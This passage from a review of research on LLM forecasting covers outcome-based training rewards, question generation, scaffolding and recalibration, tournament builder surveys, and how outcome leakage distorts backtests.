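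Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. It subtracts the average reward for a question and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The 70% forecast from the earlier example would then receive an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, and training would push the model toward 90%. The trained model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's written reasoning described this as very unlikely, and its forecast was 0.000. When the researchers removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%.

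In the corrected version, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because a second pass let it memorize the outcomes.

The best version, which averaged seven answers, had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. Averaging may account for some of the lead over o1. Another trained version, for which the study reports no averaging, scored 0.192, but its lead over o1 was not statistically significant.

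Polymarket's price at the same moment scored 0.151. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the small model and the market, whose traders could use far more information than a set of headlines. The experiment shows that training on outcomes can improve a model's forecasts, but the trained model did not outperform the market.

### Training questions written from the news

Markets supply too few questions for large-scale training, so researchers began to generate them from news. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model news published before a chosen date and had it write questions about what would happen next. A separate model determined each outcome from later coverage, and the researchers discarded questions it could not resolve with high confidence. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 of these questions, having it answer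 each one four times and using the log score as the reward.

They tested it on 500 more questions generated from news and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | News questions: Brier score | News questions: calibration error |
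|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained one seven times its size, but before training it had done hardly better than always answering 50%. Much of the improvement may also be calibration. Shifting the original model's Metaculus forecasts, group by group, to match the observed frequencies would have lowered its Brier score by at least the square of its calibration error, or 0.047. Training lowered it by 0.068. A correction fitted to known outcomes overstates the benefit of recalibration, so the true share is uncertain, but a model can improve a great deal on this test without becoming much better at telling likelier events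 from less likely ones.

Chandak and colleagues see the yes-or-no format as part of the problem, because a model with bad reasoning can still answer correctly about half the time. They instead generated questions with short written answers, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, because a model is much less likely to guess a name by luck.

The researchers used software to turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 candidate questions, and kept 52,000. At one stage, over 40% of the questions contained the answer, for example in the background paragraph. When the researchers trained the model without removing these giveaways, it got worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 carefully filtered questions produced better results than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the giveaways.

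The model gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right. Under the adapted Brier reward, it earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and loses *q*² if it is wrong. Unlikely guesses therefore earn almost nothing, even when their stated probabilities are accurate. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated at 5%, earns an average of 0.0025. Models trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each correct answer raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to state. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Training on correctness alone, without the Brier term, produced badly overconfident forecasts.

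The final model, OpenForecaster8B, started from Qwen3-8B and was also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 written-answer questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with roughly fifteen times as many parameters. OpenForecaster8B named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models.

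### A stronger starting model with better research

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic tested whether training would still help a more capable system. Mantic's software first researches a question and summarizes what it finds. A language model then describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, each with its own timing and weight, and the software turns these into a probability. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b for this second step on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, using the Brier score as the reward. Training with the log score was less stable, perhaps because its penalty has no upper limit.

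The test used Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 and Metaculus's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading general models in the comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of such questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3.

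Training helped more when the model had Mantic's research and scenario tools. Without them, the same model gained only about 3 points from training and never reached the level the fully equipped model had before training. The trained model's forecasts also differed from those of the leading models. When Mantic looked for the best mix of five forecasts, two of the five came from the trained model.

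The dates of Mantic's training questions weaken the result. The questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some of them are about events after the test period. A question from the autumn, or the research attached to it, can reveal who won an election in the spring. This leakage may have improved the score of 45.8.

Thinking Machines' own recipe avoids this overlap by training on events that closed before 20 October 2025 and testing on events first observed on or after that date. It also uses more recent models. Training on 1,024 questions improved GLM-5.3's Brier score from 0.205 to 0.153 and Qwen3.8-27B's from 0.200 to 0.171. Always forecasting the share of training questions that resolved Yes would have scored 0.229. GLM-5.3 improved unevenly, reaching 0.178 halfway through its first pass over the questions, then slipping to 0.194 before improving again. The test has only 256 questions,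 and some concern the same event, such as the three possible results of one football match, so the final scores are not reliable to three decimal places.

### Optimizing a prompt to match the crowd

A model can be trained to match crowd forecasts instead of outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a good crowd's forecast will be near 70%, while the outcome can only be recorded as 1 or 0. But the model also learns the crowd's bias.

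Metaculus tried something similar with prompts, the written instructions that a model receives. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Wilson used software to search for prompts that improved a model's forecasts. The software scored forecasts as if the crowd forecast were the true probability, rather than waiting for outcomes. By this measure, the best prompts clearly improved GPT-4.1-nano, moderately improved GPT-4.1, and did not improve DeepSeek-R1.

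Metaculus tested the optimized prompt in a live tournament in autumn 2025 and published a second part of the analysis in May 2026. Over about 350 questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points a question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one. The optimized prompt had brought the model's forecasts closer to the crowd's, but it apparently made them less accurate.

Metaculus offers several explanations but has tested none of them. Some crowd forecasts may have been out of date when the software used them. The software may have tuned the prompt to people's opinions where these differed from the facts. It judged single forecasts, while the live system combined several. The questions used for tuning may have differed from those in the tournament.

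The difference of 1.95 points may also be luck. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison of its own systems, the 95% confidence interval for one system over about 297 questions was typically 3 or 4 points either side of its average. Luck affects two versions of one model in much the same way, so the interval for the difference between them could be narrower, but the gap is still small. In the same comparison, a GPT-4.1 system labeled as having an optimized prompt came seventh of 65, with 6.84 points, and no GPT-4.1 system with the ordinary prompt appeared in the top twelve. If it was the same optimized prompt, the ranking of the two prompts had reversed within a few months.

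Another reason the test is weak evidence about imitation training is that changing a prompt does not change the model. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one to match the crowd's forecasts and the other to predict the outcomes. None of the training studies described here made that comparison.

### How far the gains carry over

Training carries over to questions from new sources. The model in *Future-as-Label* learned from machine-written questions and also improved on questions that people had written for Metaculus. OpenForecaster8B's main test drew on five news outlets that had supplied none of its training questions. Its calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and science that involve no forecasting, so part of what it learned seems to be a general tendency to match confidence to knowledge.

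Chandak and colleagues found that training only on questions with written answers did not help with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they trained on both. This is evidence that outcome training helps most with kinds of question that recur. The experiments do not separately test events with no close precedent, where a theory of the ceiling would predict that the gains run out.

The results for long-range forecasts are mixed. Researchers can't yet score forecasts for 2028, but they can check whether the forecasts contradict one another. The paper on OpenForecaster8B reports that contradictions fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. A post about the project, *OpenForecaster*, gives overall reductions of 15% and 4%. It also shows that results got worse, by 46% and 37% on the two measures, for one of the simplest checks, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite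 add up to 100%.

Training on outcomes works in at least one very different field. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on records of fewer than a thousand training runs, matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting how a language model's error would fall during training. Each record contains a whole curve of measurements, so a model can learn far more from it than from a single Yes or No. But the small model was trained on the same subject it was predicting, so its success doesn't show that skill at predicting elections would transfer to predicting training runs.

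All the gains from training reported above come from backtests, and there is less evidence from live questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists tournaments against experts and trading with real money as tests that OpenForecaster8B has not yet undergone. Mantic beat the crowd forecast in a live Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, but with models it had not fine-tuned.

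Live use also requires a model to search for evidence, a skill that most of these experiments did not train. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including Mantic's, collected the background material before training began, so the model learned to weigh evidence but not to look for it. Resolved questions are difficult to use for teaching a model to search because it may find the answer. *FutureWorld* instead trains on live questions and delivers the reward when they resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also uses questions that are still open while the model searches. Some resolve only three to seven days after the forecast, which keeps the wait short but gives the model no practice at forecasting a year ahead.

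## Component tests and builder surveys on what makes a forecasting system accurate

A builder can improve a forecasting system without further training of the model by changing its scaffolding, the software around the model. Scaffolding controls what the model reads, how many times it answers, and how those answers become one forecast. Experiments that change one part and keep the rest fixed give the best evidence of what each part contributes, but researchers have run them on only a few parts. Much of the other evidence comes from surveys that compare builders' designs with their tournament scores.

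### One question from start to finish

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches and forecasts in a loop. One of its test questions was whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. Donald Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. The answer depends on what the website displays, not on the gulf's official name, so the system has to read the resolution rule closely to know what to look for.

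At each step, the model writes a short record, which Murphy calls a belief state. It contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side, and the questions still open. The open questions split the problem into parts and help the model write its next search. The model then searches, opens a page, fetches data or submits its forecast. It has at most ten steps.

| Step | Probability | What the model found or concluded |
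|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | Nothing yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time |
| 2 | 65% | Trump had signed the order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–8 | 65% | Several searches settled nothing |
| 9 | 65% | WorldAtlas uses fixed map images |
| 10 | 28% | Sites with fixed images take one to three years to update |

The 1% is a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. It was a poor guide because most attempts to rename a place do not have a president's support. The estimate later fell from 65% to 28% without a new search, because the model already had signs that somebody would have to edit the maps by hand but did not factor them in until its final forecast.

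The system ran five times on this question, and the four runs not shown in the table missed the decisive point about the maps. The average of all five forecasts was 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the average had a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the run in the table. The five runs' own scores averaged about 0.36, so averaging the forecasts was slightly better than picking a run at random, but worse than using the one run that had caught the point about the maps.

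### Recalibration with Platt scaling

A system can finish by recalibrating its forecast, which means correcting it for a consistent tendency such as excessive caution. One common method is Platt scaling:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the original forecast, *p*′ is the corrected one, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The builder chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit the system's past forecasts to their outcomes.

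Suppose *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and its logit is 1.39. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.08, which means odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The same calculation turns 20% into 11% and leaves 50% unchanged. A *b* above 1 suits a system that is too cautious, while overconfidence calls for a value below 1. Changing *a* moves every forecast in the same direction, which helps if a system predicts Yes too often.

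Platt scaling with a positive *b* never changes the order of the forecasts, so it improves calibration without improving discrimination. When *a* is 0, it also cannot move a forecast from the wrong side of 50% to the right one. With *b* = 1.5, the WorldAtlas forecast would have worsened from 57% to 60%.

Metaculus tested Platt scaling, a method of recalibrating probabilities, on tournament forecasts from the first half of 2025. It improved the systems' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Murphy found no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an earlier test with Kimi K2.5 had shown small gains. The benefit depends on how badly calibrated a system is. Even a small correction can change the result of a close comparison. Metaculus cites a system by Phan and colleagues whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 on 177 questions.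 This moved it past the human crowd's 0.0952, but nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

Some builders skip the fitting and push forecasts toward 0 or 100%, which is called extremizing. Several builders tried this and gave it up, according to Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, a collection of 37 builders' comments from spring 2026.

### Tests that change one part

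Murphy tested the belief state by running the same search loop with and without it on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. He reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The table shows the market results converted back to Brier scores.

| Model | Market questions, without belief state | Market questions, with belief state | Change in overall Brier Index (95% interval) |
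|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

The belief state helped both Gemini models but did not help GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the benefit came on market questions, where the prompt included the market price, so these were not independent forecasts. The price alone was already a good forecast, scoring about 0.034, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than that without the belief state. With the belief state, its five runs also differed much less from one another on these questions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the model near the price. Murphy's full system was significantly more accurate overall than a baseline made of market prices and base rates, but its lead on market questions alone was not significant.

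Murphy also tried replacing the model's informal updates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For example, if an event has a 50% chance and a news report is three times more likely to appear if the event is going to happen than if it is not, the chance rises to 75%. For each search result, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and then if it were not. The software then updated the forecast using the ratio of the two ratings.

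On 80 questions, the starting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.136. The best version of the formal method lowered this to 0.117, and the model's informal updates lowered it to 0.088. The formal method did worse even though Murphy tuned it on the same questions. Bayes' rule is sound, so the problem probably lies in the ratings and in the overlap between search results, which makes the formula count the same evidence twice. When Metaculus searched for better prompts, those with "Bayesian" in their titles also did significantly worse, though the sample was small.

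Averaging more runs improved Murphy's system, and averaging the logits worked slightly better than averaging the probabilities. The choice matters most when runs disagree. Forecasts of 50% and 98% have an ordinary average of 74%, but averaging their logits gives 87.5%, because this method gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. In a preliminary test, Murphy had another model read the reasoning from all the runs and produce the final forecast, but this worked less well than a simple average.

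The choice of search service seems to matter little. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reported that systems using the news service AskNews did better than those using Exa or Perplexity. When Metaculus extended the comparison to three seasons, no service had a consistent or statistically significant advantage. More evidence, including a component test of the AIA Forecaster, supports searching repeatedly, with each search building on the last. Giving the same model several personalities and pooling their forecasts brought little or no improvement in a Metaculus test, but the test had only 30 questions.

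### What the builder surveys found

Metaculus surveys the builders who enter systems in its tournaments. In autumn 2025, 39 builders responded, including 29 prize winners. For spring 2026, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers 48 builders and gives correlations for the 42 systems that had answered at least 100 questions. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.

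| Feature | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | +0.48 among prize winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 among prize winners | +0.02 |
| Model calls per question | About 28 for winners, 7 for others | +0.20 |
| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The spring survey did not confirm the autumn results. None of its 33 features had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy after Metaculus adjusted for the number of tests. But the samples are too small to rule much out. The spring correlation for research sources has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the autumn figure. The two surveys also measured success differently. The autumn figure for sources uses total score, which rewards a system for answering every question, while the spring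 figures use the average score per question.

Capping forecasts may help, depending on how often a system blunders. Suppose a system's 99% forecast is capped at 95%. On the log score, multiplied by 100, the cap lowers the score by 4 points if the event happens and raises it by 161 if it does not. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 2.5% of the system's 99% forecasts are wrong. A system that sometimes misreads questions will easily exceed that rate, but a more reliable one may not.

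These surveys report correlations, so they cannot show that any feature caused a better score. Builders chose their own designs, and those with more money can pay for a better model, more searches and more model calls at once. Builders also chose whether to respond, except that Metaculus required prize winners to answer the spring survey. Winners therefore made up 62% of respondents but only 28% of participating owners. A useful feature can also look useless because many people implement it badly. Combining several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 with score in spring, although direct tests show that averaging helps.

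The strongest correlation in spring, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Checking similar questions or prediction markets came next, at 0.34, but a system that does this may not be forecasting independently.

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best systems with scaffolding beat a simple baseline by 5 to 11 points a question, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the lead equals roughly six to twelve months of model progress. The estimate probably overstates what a typical builder gains, because it uses only the top five entrants, who were also partly lucky.

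Tournament rankings also suggest that scaffolding has become more important. Metaculus' simple systems search once, answer a short prompt five times and combine the answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of these systems ranked 2nd in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026.

### Recurrent errors

Systems sometimes treat an open question as already resolved. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), an interview study of 15 prize-winning builders, reports several examples. One system was almost certain that Google's share price would go above a certain level because it had done so before. Another confused the current date with one in an earlier year. A builder in the Metaculus collection lost 90 points because the prompt did not tell the system to assume that the event had not happened yet.

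Mistakes with units are just as damaging. According to Metaculus, nostreambot, the best open-source system in autumn 2025, lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug. Scaffolding that adds 8 points a question would need ten questions to make up that loss.

Outdated news causes errors when a question depends on a recent figure. One builder traced many of his system's mistakes to missing the latest value or underestimating how much it could vary. But a system can also use the age of information as evidence. One of the best systems in the interviews had to forecast the number of cities shown on a web page. It counted 29 dots in a screenshot, then found that nobody had updated the page since 2022 and that its author had changed jobs. It gave 29 a probability of 90%, and its builder said the question went very well.

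Other pages are unreadable to a system because they were built for people to click through. Public data often sits in interactive dashboards that show the right number only after a visitor sets several filters, and search engines may not index the result. One builder wanted his system to forecast the price of plywood, but it could not easily get the price that the hardware chain Home Depot publishes. Another builder's worst failure came when a system misread a foreign-language website.

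*Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, a builder's account of his own experiments, argues that invented facts are a bigger weakness than poor reasoning. An invented fact can produce a confident forecast with a sensible explanation, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

Some failures produce no visible error. One builder added an expensive model that used up the daily budget after about four questions, and the system then answered 50% to all the others. In another system, a bug inserted the wrong text into the prompt, but the model still returned plausible forecasts.

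### Where builders go wrong

Builders often add complexity that does not improve accuracy. One builder interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues had six models forecast low, middle and high scenarios, and then low, middle and high versions of each, for 54 forecasts per question. Another weighted eight forecasts by the models' stated confidence, then adjusted the weights because the models gave similar confidence to everything. Both systems were among the less competitive in the sample, while a builder with a top-five system called complexity "unintuitively bad".

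The Metaculus collection describes a builder who came 20th in autumn with a fairly simple system, then added extremizing, blending with crowd forecasts, and a rule against forecasting when research was thin. The system fell to about 63rd. The builder had not tested the changes separately, so it is unclear which of them hurt, and stronger competition may explain part of the fall.

Complexity seems more useful in research than in reasoning. Several of the better systems in the interviews searched repeatedly or had a separate fact-checking step. In the spring survey, builders who focused on reasoning tended to score lower than those who focused on research, although the correlation of −0.26 was not significant. The interviews are not conclusive, because they covered only prize winners, and unsuccessful builders may have done the same things.

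Testing is expensive relative to the prizes. Suppose a change improves the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and the difference between the old and new versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. The builder needs 400 questions before the average improvement is twice its standard error. At the $1 a question that one builder reported, each version would cost $400 to run, while most prizes are at best a few thousand dollars. Only two of the 15 interviewees described testing on past questions. A third used a set of 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy".

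Most builders read their systems' output instead, and after the first weeks they mainly checked forecasts that looked strange. This catches a forecast of 99% that should be 5%, but it will usually miss one of 60% that should be 40%.

### Reliable and unreliable steps

Machines are reliable at repetitive steps such as running many searches, reading the results, and averaging several forecasts of their own. They can also weigh written evidence well enough that Murphy's formal rule made their forecasts worse. A model can produce a base rate instantly, but it may choose the wrong comparison, as it did for WorldAtlas. When Murphy supplied base rates for questions about data series, they made almost no difference, because the system found better data by searching.

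The systems still fail mostly at steps that a careful person finds easy, such as noticing that a deadline is in the future, reading a number off a dashboard, or seeing that a price is in the wrong currency. Dhawka and colleagues suggest that the best forecasts will probably still need people to access and read some sources. Tournament rules barred the builders from intervening in their systems' forecasts, so the results do not show how much accuracy such help would add.

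## Tests on past questions

A backtest measures how well a system forecasts by running it on questions that have already resolved. The tester allows the system only information that people could have had on some past date, then scores its forecasts against the recorded outcomes. This lets a builder check whether a new version forecasts better without waiting for events to happen, which may take months. One run can cover thousands of questions, enough to detect differences in Brier score that would be too small to detect with a season of live questions. But the tester must keep the outcomes from the system, and most leaks make the system look better than it is.

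### How outcomes leak

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, collected examples of leakage from published tests and from their own searches.

A model tested on past questions may have learned the outcomes in training. Using only questions that resolved after its stated knowledge cutoff does not rule this out, because developers publish that date as a guide for users and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues could not confirm that the model had learned the date in training, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model may have guessed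 the day. A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves few questions to test, since developers now release models soon after their cutoffs.

Search results can leak later information even when the tester restricts them by date. Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. A search for its name, limited to January to September of that year, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. Publishers edit pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently shows the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Deleting pages that contain later information does not correct the ranking of the remaining pages.

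Testing only on resolved questions can also reveal some of the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. In a 2025 test of this kind, the answer must be No, because a Yes could not resolve until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On Metaculus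 questions, the same method was right only 55% of the time. The model could not have had information about the events, so it must have used clues in the wording.

### Claims of parity in 2024

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that a "silicon crowd", the combined forecasts of 12 language models, rivaled a human crowd on 31 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A test this small can detect only large differences. If the gap between the two crowds' scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, its average over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.018. The test would then probably miss a gap of 0.025, the difference between the public and the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

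Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety went further the same year in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system's narrow lead over a human crowd depended on Platt scaling. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, publicly questioned the knowledge cutoff of the model they used, and an informal attempt to replicate the result failed.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) made a better-documented claim for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them, searches further to resolve them, and replaces the average forecast only if its confidence in the change is high. Finally, the system adjusts the forecast using Platt scaling.

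On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 (lower is better). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Before Platt scaling, the system had scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. But Alur and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system still scored better than they did, even at the setting that gave the superforecasters their best score.

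Some of these forecasts were not independent, because the system's prompt included the market price for the 76 questions taken from prediction markets. On those questions, the system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it. The superforecasters scored 0.074, and the price alone scored 0.096. Market questions are a small part of the set, so withholding the price would have worsened the overall score by only about 0.0015.

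Leakage matters more because the lead is so small. In one case, the system searched for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 2024, and the search service returned a price from July 2025. Alur and colleagues had a language model review 4,411 search responses, checked a sample of its decisions by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of the responses contained information from after the cutoff. Removing every forecast that the model flagged raised the score of a simplified version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing its forecasts with 50% on questions that had at least five flags raised the score to 0.1166.

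These checks make a large distortion unlikely, but they can't rule out one as large as the 0.0034 lead. In the hand-checked sample, the reviewer missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. If a leak cuts the squared error on a question from 0.11 to 0.01, leaks on about 17 of the 498 questions would account for the whole lead. The reviewer also looked for explicit signs of later knowledge, so it could miss an outcome that the model remembered from training but didn't mention. The main model was OpenAI's o3, which has a stated cutoff before the questions but was released in April 2025, after many of them had resolved.

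Alur and colleagues also measured how much search helps. The model scored 0.1230 without search. They compared two commercial search services, each used in two ways.

| Search service | Three queries chosen at the start | Repeated searches, each building on the last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

The weakest combination was hardly better than no search, which may explain why earlier researchers found no benefit. Part of the gain from search in a backtest could come from leaks, since a search can return the outcome as well as evidence. A small live test is evidence against that explanation. In August 2025, the system forecast 250 open prediction-market questions a night for a week. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The market scored 0.111, which is not significantly different from the system's score with search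 on so few questions.

On a harder set, made from 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each, the market scored 0.111, better than the system's 0.126. A mix of about two-thirds market price and one-third system forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts may have contained information that the market price lacked, but leaked outcomes would produce the same gain. When Alur and colleagues tried gpt-oss-120b on this set, it scored 0.108, apparently better than the market. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions.

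### Telling a model to forget

Newer models have later training cutoffs, which leaves fewer questions that resolved after them, so some researchers have used older questions and instructed the model to ignore everything after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The models were instructed to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have been about equally accurate on both groups.

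The models still did better on events they could have learned about. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups of questions. The remaining advantage averaged 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length, about three times the gap between the public and the superforecasters. Question difficulty does not explain this advantage, because early forecasts by Metaculus members scored similarly on both groups, with 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

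A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 were about equally accurate on events that neither could have known about. On questions that resolved in late 2024, before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204.

Reading the models' reasoning would usually not have exposed the problem. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations did not refer to later events, and these models had the larger gap. A model can cite a sensible base rate and still give a forecast suspiciously close to the outcome. Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and listed the parliaments that had ratified the decision.

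The problem was worst for famous events. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found little sign of recall on 3,000 Polymarket questions, which the models answered without search. Four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on questions resolved before 2025, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions resolved after June 2025 (lower is better). If the models had remembered many outcomes, they should have done better on the older questions. Polymarket has many questions about sports results and cryptocurrency prices, which may rarely appear in training text. The comparison is imperfect because the later period began before the stated cutoffs of three of the four models.

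### Frozen archives and screened search

The easiest way to prevent search leaks is to save the pages before the outcome occurs. For the second version of *Bench to the Future* (2026), a benchmark introduced in 2025, the developers collect pages for each question while it is still open, and systems tested later can search only that collection. The developers have to plan each question set in advance, and a system can't find anything they failed to save. The order of results still depends on a current Google search, so it can reflect later events.

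In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) used a general news archive instead so that they could write the questions afterwards. Their main test has 287 questions and a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before that date, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles, and its ranking uses only those documents. Systems can also search the live web through a reviewing model, which sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether each page's text was public by 1 July. The reviewing model withheld 16% of pages.

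Eight models answered the full set of questions under four conditions, except for a few questions that some models declined. The table gives results for five of the models, converted to Brier scores. Always forecasting 62%, the share of questions that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.236.

| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
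| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from using both sources. Since the archive contains no later pages, most of the benefit of search here must come from real evidence. Models that read more pages also tended to gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and improved less than most of the others.

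On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored close to the market price, and the best three scored slightly better. This is limited evidence of parity because there were few questions and many of the markets were thinly traded. Among the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, the median market had a total trading volume of only about $10,000.

The question set may also have the Queen Elizabeth flaw. Wang and colleagues required Polymarket questions to have resolved by 16 September, but one of their examples asks whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. That question could not have resolved No by the 16th, so it could qualify only if the answer was Yes. A model that doesn't know about the 16 September cutoff can't deduce this, but it would still benefit if it leaned toward Yes.

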